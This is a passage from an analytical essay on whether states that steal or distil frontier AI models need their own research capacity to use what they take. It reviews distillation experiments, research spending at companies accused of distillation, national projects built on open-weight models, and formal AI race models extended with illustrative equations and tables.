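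Their largest dataset had 150 million tokens. Lambert estimates that the exchanges of Moonshot and MiniMax came to at least a thousand times as much, so the amount of data is less of an obstacle now. Newer experiments also train models on the steps by which another model reaches its answers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on such reasoning from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on school arithmetic problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55. On the harder MATH benchmark it reached only 12 to 16 per cent, compared with 11 for a version trained only on questions and answers. The starting scores are so low that the model may also have had to learn how to present an answer, which would exaggerate its gain in arithmetic.

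DeepSeek itself tested a wider range of student models by training several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compiled the results below.

| Student | Score on AIME | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| *R1 itself* | 79.8% | 97.3% |

These are final scores, and the larger students would have done better even without R1's help, so a test for complements in use has to compare gains. Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2025 that a version of the 32-billion-parameter model without distilled reasoning scored about 27 per cent on AIME. If that is a fair starting point, R1's outputs added about 46 points to the largest student's score. The smallest student finished at 28.9, so it cannot have gained more than that. On MATH, the same version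 of the large model already scored 84 per cent, and R1's outputs added only about 10 points. A more capable student therefore benefits more when the material is hard, but may benefit less when it could nearly manage without help.

A teacher model can also be too advanced for its student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairs of teacher and student models and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often taught less effectively than one with 32 billion. R1 often failed to help a student with 3 billion parameters. Teachers from very different model families also tended to give worse results, perhaps because their way of reasoning was unfamiliar to the student. Cohen and Levinthal made a similar claim about how people learn.

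*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a test of whether a student model can use a particular correct solution. The researchers reveal part of the solution and measure how often the model can finish it. This measures the ability to absorb knowledge more directly than a company's research budget does.

The student in these experiments is a model, though, and a laboratory without researchers can download a very capable one. Muennighoff and colleagues took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's AIME score from 27 to 50 per cent, or to 57 when they made it think for longer. Most of the ability they drew on came from Alibaba, which trained the student, and Google, which trained the teacher.

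They did use some judgement of their own in choosing the 1,000 examples from a collection of 59,000 for difficulty, quality and variety. When they picked 1,000 at random, the model scored 37 per cent instead of 50. When they used all 59,000, it scored 53, but training took more than fifty times as much computing. A laboratory that cannot tell good examples from bad ones might therefore make up for it by using more chips, at least for school mathematics, where the problems already exist and the answers are easy to check. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 13-point gain from careful selection is four problems.

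Someone who stole the weights would have the teacher model itself and would not need any of this to run it. The experiments are more relevant to a state that wants to train its own model on a stolen model's outputs.

### Research at the accused companies

Two of the companies accused of distillation, Z.ai and MiniMax, increased their research spending, although we would expect them to spend less if distillation replaced research. According to the prospectuses for their January 2026 listings in Hong Kong, Z.ai's research and development expenses rose from about 84 million yuan in 2022 to about 2.2 billion in 2024, and MiniMax's rose from about $11 million to $189 million. But both were new companies in a booming industry, so their research would probably have grown in any case, and access to the outputs of American models could still have made it grow more slowly.

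Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same disclosures to compare the share of research and development compute spending that companies devote to final training runs. A company that learns what works from frontier developers should be able to skip many experiments and devote a larger share to final runs. The share was about 10 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, about 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax.

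MiniMax, which had by far the most exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's count, does seem to have saved on experiments. But the share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only guess at. Without that model, it falls to about 12 per cent, which they consider a lower bound. They draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Even on the higher estimate, MiniMax spent about $109 million in a year on compute for other purposes, such as experiments and generating data. Z.ai spent about $189 million.

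The accused companies have also published methods that other laboratories use. DeepSeek reduced the memory needed to run a model by compressing the intermediate results it stores for each conversation. It also developed a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that beat the group's average. A researcher quoted by Scientific American thought that R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025. Moonshot published a training method called MuonClip, which it used to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without the sudden rises in error that can ruin a large run. Even at the upper estimate in the table, its exchanges with Claude contain only about half a per cent as many tokens, though developers use distilled data late in training, when each token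 has more influence.

Companies that did little but copy would be unlikely to produce such work. The published research does not rule out that distillation replaced some of the companies' own research, because MiniMax might have run more experiments if it had not been able to query Claude. The six companies are also not a random sample of those that distil. They attracted attention because their models are good, and a company with no research that distilled Claude and got a poor model would probably never have appeared in the advisory. The accused companies therefore show that heavy distillation and serious research can go together, but not that distillation fails without research.

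### What others have built on published weights

Open-weight models give every country roughly what it would get by stealing weights, though some months behind the frontier. They also come with documentation, a licence and free software to run them. A country that struggles to adapt a published model would therefore struggle even more with a stolen one. Success with a published model is weaker evidence of how well a country could use stolen weights.

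American companies use Moonshot's published models in different ways. According to Fortune, the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi K2.6 "lower-level work", Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and Thinking Machines used one to produce data for a new model. DoorDash needed the least AI research and Thinking Machines the most, which fits the earlier distinction between running a stolen model, adapting it and building a successor.

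Several governments have supported projects on the same basis. Singapore, Abu Dhabi and South Korea started with very different research bases.

**Singapore's** small national programme, AI Singapore, trained its first language models for Southeast Asia from scratch in 2023, but they were small and soon fell behind. The programme then switched to adapting foreign models, first from Meta and Google and then, in November 2025, from Alibaba's Qwen family. It reported that the Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on the programme's own test of the region's languages. Free foreign technology thus replaced one kind of research, the training of new models, but theSingapore team kept the people who understood the languages and knew how to test a model in them.

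Abu Dhabi had money, chips and an AI university that recruits researchers from around the world. In September 2025 the university and the technology company G42 presented K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They said it matched much larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that some of the test problems were also in the training data, and that another model had helped choose the answers. In their own comparison, K2 Think did no better than other open models of similar size. The university has since trained a larger model from scratch and built the next K2 Think on it.

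South Korea has several large companies with AI laboratories. In July 2025 one of them, SK Telecom, released A.X 4.0, a version of Qwen2.5 that it had trained further on Korean text. The company reported that the model scored 78.3 on a Korean-language knowledge test, compared with 72.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The government nevertheless wanted models built without foreign weights, and chose five teams to compete to build them. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, one of the country's leading AI companies, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Qwen to process images. SK Telecom stayed in the competition with a much larger model that it had trained from scratch.

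All three teams got a useful model much more cheaply than by training one from scratch. Beyond that, the results are hard to compare because each team chose its own tests. Abu Dhabi had far more resources than Singapore, but its first attempt added less than it seemed to. If anything, the projects suggest that knowing a language or subject well and testing honestly matter as much when adapting a model as skill in training models.

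The evidence on research spending is a little clearer. When the price of a good foreign model fell almost to zero, Singapore responded by giving up training from scratch, while Abu Dhabi and South Korea went on to pay for it. They probably did so mainly to avoid depending on a foreign company that could stop publishing its weights at any time, rather than to get more out of foreign models. A state that relies on theft has the same worry, since its supply could end as soon as the victim's security improves.

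Free models have also become standard in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that, among the papers from 2026 in its sample that used several model families, 87 per cent used open-weight models and 62 per cent used Qwen. Researchers can examine the internals of such models and retrain them, which they cannot do with a model they can only query.

All three governments already had AI researchers when they started, and a state that has none is unlikely to announce a national model. It could still download an open-weight model, hire some engineers and use the model unchanged in its ministries. This is the case in which theft should work best without domestic research, but a ministry that quietly runs someone else's model has no reason to publish the results.

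## How absorptive capacity changes the predictions of AI race models

Formal models of AI races describe states or companies competing to develop a powerful AI system first. Researchers use them to predict how fast the competitors will go, how much safety they will give up, and whether they could agree to slow down. The answers usually depend on how far the laggard trails the leader, and theft can change that distance. Yet most race models either leave out technology transfer or assume that leaked technology works equally well for every recipient.

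### What leaks in existing race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a random level of capability. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

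A spy in this model could only find out how capable the other teams are, but even that can be harmful. For two teams that each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, with capabilities between 0 and 2, the model puts the risk of disaster at 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both teams know both. The risk rises because a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

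When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level in this example equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If theft let the laggard close half the gap, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.3, and the risk would rise to 70 per cent. If the laggard could not use what it stole, the lead would stay at 0.6, though the leader might still cut safety if it overestimated the laggard. The model cannot represent the difference between these cases because each team's capability is fixed.

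Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend this approach by letting luck affect who wins. They too take each state's research capability as given, for instance by its GDP or military spending. They mention espionage as one reason states might know each other's capabilities. In their model, the race is usually safer when states have this knowledge than when each knows only its own capability, except when a small advantage almost decides who wins. Here too, espionage gives a state estimates of its rival's capability but none of the rival's technology.

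Several 2026 models leave out leaks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company's capability is the sum of its own past efforts, and in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) it is the time the company has spent developing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the frontrunner's advantage as a fixed number.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers the opposite extreme, an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its findings at once and all work from one shared frontier. The laboratories slow down to the pace they would choose together, presumably because none can pull ahead. Differences in absorptive capacity weaken this result. If some laboratories learn faster from the same publications, they can still get ahead, so they have some reason to race.

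### Two models with a thief

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes leaks in a model of a leading country and a follower. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where δ is the share of the gap that leaked knowledge closes in a month. Gan sets δ at 10.6 per cent to fit two guesses from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation: that the follower is six months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Leaks then account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

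The δ in this equation stays the same whatever research the follower does, so its researchers never help it understand what leaks. A country that closed all its laboratories would keep four fifths of its initial speed, and if the leader stopped, the country would still close half the remaining gap every six and a half months. The follower's research even reduces what it gets from leaks, because a narrower gap leaves less to learn. To that extent, research and leaks are substitutes in use. They are also partly complements, because Gan assumes that better AI speeds up research, so a follower whose models improve through leaks also makes faster progress on its own.

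Gan calls these leaks "algorithmic diffusion", meaning the spread of knowledge of methods rather than finished models. A fixed δ is least plausible for this kind of knowledge. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that it leaks all the time, through theft, published papers and the hiring of rivals' staff, and that this keeps the big American and Chinese companies within about a year of each other. But these companies all have strong laboratories, so their small lags are no evidence that a country without any could keep up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise warns that theft could erase much of a leader's lead even if no model weights were stolen. The size of that loss would depend on how well the thief could use what it stole.

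*Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) comes closest to modeling a thief with limited abilities, though it is about companies in general. Company A looks for a breakthrough and then develops it into a product. Company B cannot do research, but it can develop the product if its spies learn of the breakthrough. A gives up its search once it becomes too pessimistic about finding anything, and it gives up sooner if it expects B to be spying.

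How much sooner depends on how fast B can develop the product. According to their formulas, certain espionage divides the value of a breakthrough to A by

1 + λ_B/(r + λ_A)

where λ_A and λ_B are the rates at which the two companies finish development and r is the rate at which they discount the future. Suppose r is 0.1, λ_A is 1, and A would give up at a 20 per cent chance of success if nobody were spying. If B develops as fast as A, A gives up at 38 per cent. If B is ten times slower, A gives up at 22 per cent. A thief that can barely use what it steals hardly discourages its victim. But λ_B is a fixed number, so B cannot improve its ability by hiring engineers or doing research.

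None of these models makes the gain from theft depend on how much research the thief chooses to do. Absorptive capacity also matters when the leader gives technology away. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) studies pacts in which a laggard promises not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A laggard that could not use those discoveries would have little reason to keep its promise. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so theft by such a laggard would increase the danger only if it could turn what it stole into a working technology.

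### The copying example with absorptive capacity

In the copying example, a state with a fixed endowment gained as much from each unit it copied as any other state would. Absorptive capacity can go into that example as one extra fraction. If X is what the state spends on research and T what it spends on theft, its capability becomes

X + 10√T × X/(X + 25)

The fraction is Grünfeld's formula for absorptive capacity, set so that a state that does 25 units of research can use half of what it copies. These numbers and all those in the combined models that follow are invented to show how the theories fit together, not to estimate what any real state would do.

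| Endowment | Research if anyone can use the loot | Research if using it takes research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 0 | 21 |
| 100 | 75 | 87 |
| 400 | 375 | 378 |

Without absorptive capacity in the model, the state with an endowment of 25 only steals and ends with a capability of 50. With absorptive capacity, it spends only 3.6 on theft, copies about 19 units, can use fewer than half of them, and ends with a capability of 30. Spending more on theft would bring in more material but leave fewer people who could understand it.

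Theft still crowds out research. Without theft, the state with an endowment of 100 would spend all of it on research, so spending 87 is a cut, though only half as large as before. The need for absorptive capacity cannot turn the cut into an increase here, because each unit spent on theft comes out of research.

The results also depend on how much local knowledge the stolen technology requires. If the 25 in the fraction were 1, as it might be for a model that needs only a little, the state with an endowment of 25 would do about 11 units of research and end with a capability of 45. If it were 0, the state would be a pure thief again. Existing race models may therefore describe the theft of weights reasonably well, at least by states that want to run the model unchanged, but they may describe the theft of training methods much less well.

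### A budget that can grow

A state with enough time can train more researchers and pay for more laboratories. Suppose it chooses its research, R, to maximise

V(K) − R, where K = R + sDγ(R)

K is the state's capability, and V(K) is the value of that capability to the state. D is the gap between the state and the frontier, s is the share of the gap that its spies can steal, and γ is the share of the stolen material that the state can use. A larger s means easier theft, for instance because the leading laboratories have worse security. The state pays only for research. This is a simplification, but the Stasi's small operating budget suggests that spying can be cheap compared with what it brings in.

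Suppose further that V(K) = v ln K, which means that each extra 1 per cent of capability is worth the same to the state. A higher v means that it values capability more. One more unit of research adds 1 + sDγ′ units of capability, where γ′ is the resulting increase in γ. Each of these units is worth v/K. The state stops expanding its research when another unit is worth exactly what it costs:

v(1 + sDγ′)/(R + sDγ) = 1

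Multiplying both sides by R gives

R = v × (R + sDγ × ε)/(R + sDγ), where ε = Rγ′/γ

ε is the percentage by which γ rises when research rises by 1 per cent. The fraction after the multiplication sign is a weighted average of 1 and ε. The weight on 1 is the capability that comes from the state's own research, and the weight on ε is the capability that comes from theft. Without theft, the average is 1 and the state does v units of research. Easier theft puts more weight on ε. It therefore raises research if ε is greater than 1, which means that absorptive capacity rises more than proportionally with research, and lowers research if ε is less than 1.

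In Grünfeld's formula, ε is always less than 1, which explains why outside knowledge always reduced research in the earlier example with a logarithm. An S-shaped curve can give a different result. For example, if γ = R²/(R² + 100), then ε = 200/(R² + 100). This is greater than 1 below 10 units of research, equal to 1 at 10 units, where the state can use half of what it steals, and less than 1 above that. The table shows what happens when sD rises from 0 to 50.

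| How much the state values capability (v) | Research without theft | Research with easy theft | Capability without theft | Capability with easy theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.4 | 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| 20 | 20 | 14.8 | 20 | 49 |

The state with a small laboratory expands it, because a few more researchers would let it use much more of what its spies steal. The state with a large laboratory can already use most of the stolen material, so theft mainly saves it work. The guns-and-butter model predicts the opposite pattern, in which the poorest side gives up producing. None of these three states would close its laboratory, however easy theft became. As sD grows without limit, their research approaches 6.8, 10 and 13.8.

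The contrast is sharper if a state needs a fixed minimum of research to use what it steals. Suppose it can use half of what it steals if it does at least 10 units of research, and none otherwise. The state with a v of 5 then ignores theft until sD reaches about 7, when it doubles its research from 5 to 10. The state with a v of 20 cuts its research steadily as theft gets easier, until it reaches 10 when sD is 20. It goes no lower, because below 10 it would lose everything its spies provide. Once theft is easy enough, both states do exactly 10 units. Researchers who looked only at states that steal successfully would find that all of them had laboratories, and might wrongly conclude that theft encourages research.

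The logarithm is a middle case. If the state valued its capability in proportion to the square root of K, as it might in a close race, easier theft would raise research whenever ε was greater than ½. If extra capability lost its value faster than under the logarithm, easier theft might not raise research even with an ε somewhat greater than 1.

Because s and D appear only as a product, a growing gap affects research in the same way as weaker security. If the leader pulls ahead, a follower with a small laboratory does more research because it has more to learn, while one with a large laboratory does less because it has more to copy. In most race models, the follower's effort depends on its chance of winning. In Gan's model, the follower's research follows a path set in advance, so it does not respond at all.

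The copying example's assumption of a fixed endowment probably fits the first year or two after theft becomes easier, and the assumption of a free budget fits a longer period. Easier theft could therefore reduce a weak state's research at first and increase it later. East German patenting fell over three-year periods when more stolen technology arrived. That could reflect a shortage of engineers, but it is also consistent with laboratories that were already large enough to use most of the stolen technology.

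### Catching up over time

Both models so far describe a single decision. Aghion and Jaravel use an equation from growth economics that follows a country from one period to the next. In simplified notation,

Aₜ₊₁ − Aₜ = nAₜ + m(Āₜ − Aₜ)

Aₜ is the country's technology in period t, and Āₜ is the frontier. The country's own innovation, n, adds to its existing technology. Imitation, m, closes a share of the gap, as δ does in Gan's model. But Aghion and Jaravel stress that imitation, like frontier research, is an investment, so m depends on what the country spends and on who works there.

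Suppose the frontier grows by a proportion g in each period. The country stops gaining or losing ground when it grows at the same rate, which happens when its technology is a share

a = m/(m + g − n)

of the frontier. The table shows this share for a g of 0.5. The last column makes the same changes to m and n for a country that starts seven months behind, like the average Chinese model.

| Change | n | m | Share of the frontier | Lag, starting from seven months |
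|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% | 7.0 months |
| Theft doubles imitation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 67% | 4.8 months |
| The country also stops its own innovation | 0 | 0.8 | 62% | 5.4 months |
| Imitation then falls to half its original rate | 0 | 0.2 | 29% | 10.5 months |

In the last column, the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, a rate based on figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, 50 per cent growth takes about 1.8 months, and a country seven months behind has 21 per cent of the frontier's level. If n is 0.1, m is then about 0.10, much lower than the 0.4 in the table, but doubling or halving it gives the same pattern.

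The third row supports the view that theft replaces research. The country no longer innovates, yet it is closer to the frontier than it was before the theft. It had little innovation to lose, because imitation already accounted for four fifths of its growth at the start, about the same share as in Gan's calibration.

The fourth row shows what happens if imitation depended on the people who were innovating. In this example, a country that does no innovation needs an m of at least 0.5 to stay at half the frontier. It can safely close its laboratories only if its engineers could keep m at 0.5 or higher without them.

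Aghion and Jaravel report evidence from American states that partly supports each side. Spending on research education did more for growth in states near the productivity frontier, and spending on two-year colleges did more in states far behind it. Imitation may therefore need technicians more than scientists. But skilled people also moved from less advanced states to more advanced ones, which accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the total effect. A country that closed its laboratories might therefore lose engineers it had meant to keep.

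The harm from closing laboratories may not show for some time. Suppose theft raises m from 0.4 to 0.8 and the country stops innovating at once, but m then falls by a fifth in each later period as experienced people leave. The country's share of the frontier rises from 50 per cent to 60, then falls to 57, 53 and 48. For the first three periods the government could cite a smaller research budget and a smaller gap, but by the seventh the country's share would be down to 34 per cent.

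Even then, the equation assumes that a country far behind the frontier has plenty to imitate, which eventually stops it from falling further. Aghion and Jaravel also discuss models in which being far behind makes imitation harder, for example because the country needs more skilled workers to catch up. If m is 0.8 times the country's share of the frontier instead of a fixed 0.4, the country again settles at 50 per cent. But if it then stops innovating and loses half its ability to imitate, it drops to 40 per cent, then 33, then 28, and keeps falling towards zero, much as in Cohen and Levinthal's lockout.

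### Which states steal

The copying example without absorptive capacity predicted that theft would appeal to nearly every state. A state with an endowment of 5 gained 17 units of capability from it, and states with endowments of 25, 100 and 400 each gained 25. If using stolen technology requires research, the gains fall to 0.6 for the smallest state and to 5, 15 and 22 for the other three, in order of endowment.

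A serious espionage programme probably also has a fixed cost, because a state needs trained hackers and a network of informants before it can steal anything. With a fixed cost of 10 units, all four states in the original example would steal, but only the two largest would once absorptive capacity is included. The theory therefore predicts that the most active thieves will not be states with nothing but states that have good laboratories and are still behind, which would also make the best use of what they stole.

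This prediction applies to knowledge. A state without laboratories would probably go after finished models, while a state with laboratories would probably want training methods as well. This difference would shrink if stolen models could do more of the research needed to understand stolen methods.

Race models with a single laggard leave out differences in how well followers can use stolen technology. In Gan's model, the same δ applies whether the follower is a country with several frontier developers or one that has only a ministry and a data centre. These differences could matter a lot to a leader deciding how much of its lead it can give up for safety. A dozen states might attempt theft, but only the few that could use what they stole would shorten the lead by much.

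### How long a theft matters

Suppose a country at half the frontier steals everything the leader has and can use it at once, so that its share jumps to 100 per cent. With the original values of n and m, its share then falls to 73, 61, 55 and 52 per cent over the next four periods. If the country instead starts with a seven-month lag, about half the benefit disappears in three months. In this equation, a single theft never changes the country's long-run share, however valuable the files are, because n and m stay the same.

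A theft has a lasting effect if it changes one of those two numbers. Stolen training methods might make the country's own researchers more productive. If n doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, a country seven months behind would settle at six months behind. This gain is much smaller than catching up with the leader completely, but it would last as long as the researchers kept working at the higher rate. The country could also learn from the theft how to copy later models faster, and doubling m would reduce the lag to 4.8 months.

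Both kinds of lasting gain require the country to have people who learn from the theft. A country that only runs stolen models could keep m high by regularly stealing new ones, but only until the victim improved its security.

Theft could also have a lasting negative effect. If a successful theft persuades a government to close its laboratories, the country may end up further behind than if its spies had failed, as in the last row of the table. Race models that treat every leak as a gain for the follower exclude this possibility.

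The temporary gain could still decide a race. In many race models, the first competitor to reach some level of capability wins everything, so a country that catches up three months before that point does not need the gain to last. A country in an open-ended competition should care much more about n and m.

### What better security does to a rival's research

In the copying example, halving the productivity of theft restores about 19 units of research in both the small state and the larger one. With absorptive capacity, research rises only from 21 to 24 units in the small state and from 87 to 96 in the larger one, because both states had cut less research to begin with. A rival is therefore most likely to increase research sharply after security improves if it could use stolen technology without laboratories and had neglected them for that reason.

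With a free budget, better security can increase one rival's research and reduce another's. If it cut sD from 50 to zero, the state with the large laboratory would increase its research from 14.8 to 20, and the state with the small one would reduce its research from 6.4 to 5. In the version with a fixed minimum, research would double in the first state and halve in the second. People who disagree about whether security would revive or weaken a rival's laboratories may have different rivals in mind, and China is more like the state with the large laboratory.

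But the extra research does not make up for the loss of stolen technology. The first state's capability falls from 49 to 20, because it had preferred the cheaper combination of research and theft. In a model with a single decision, losing access to stolen technology can raise a state's capability only if the state had been spending money on theft that it would rather have put into research, or had misjudged the value of its laboratories.

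Gan's model assumes that the follower does not respond. Halving δ, which could represent better protection of algorithmic secrets, lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up with a halted leader from 12 to 14.9 months. To cancel this delay in the simpler version of the model, where both countries move at constant speeds, the follower would have to make its own research about 60 per cent faster. With the diminishing returns Gan assumes for research, that would take about 2.6 times as much computing power. A government might manage this over a few years, though export controls on chips would make it harder.

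Absorptive capacity also makes those export controls more effective than they are in Gan's model. In that model, a 10 per cent cut in either the follower's own research or δ adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. But if the follower needs its own research to understand what leaks, a cut in research also reduces δ. If both fell by 10 per cent, the catch-up time would rise by about 1.3 months.

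The extra research might eventually outweigh the loss of stolen technology. The country that stopped innovating settled at 62 per cent of the frontier with an m of 0.8. If better security cuts m back to 0.4 and the country returns to its old innovation rate of 0.1, it settles at 50 per cent. To end up stronger than before, it would have to raise its innovation rate above 0.25, half the rate at which the frontier grows. A country with many good engineers and a government frightened by the loss of its supply might do that. One that had lost its experienced researchers would first have to train new ones while the frontier kept advancing.
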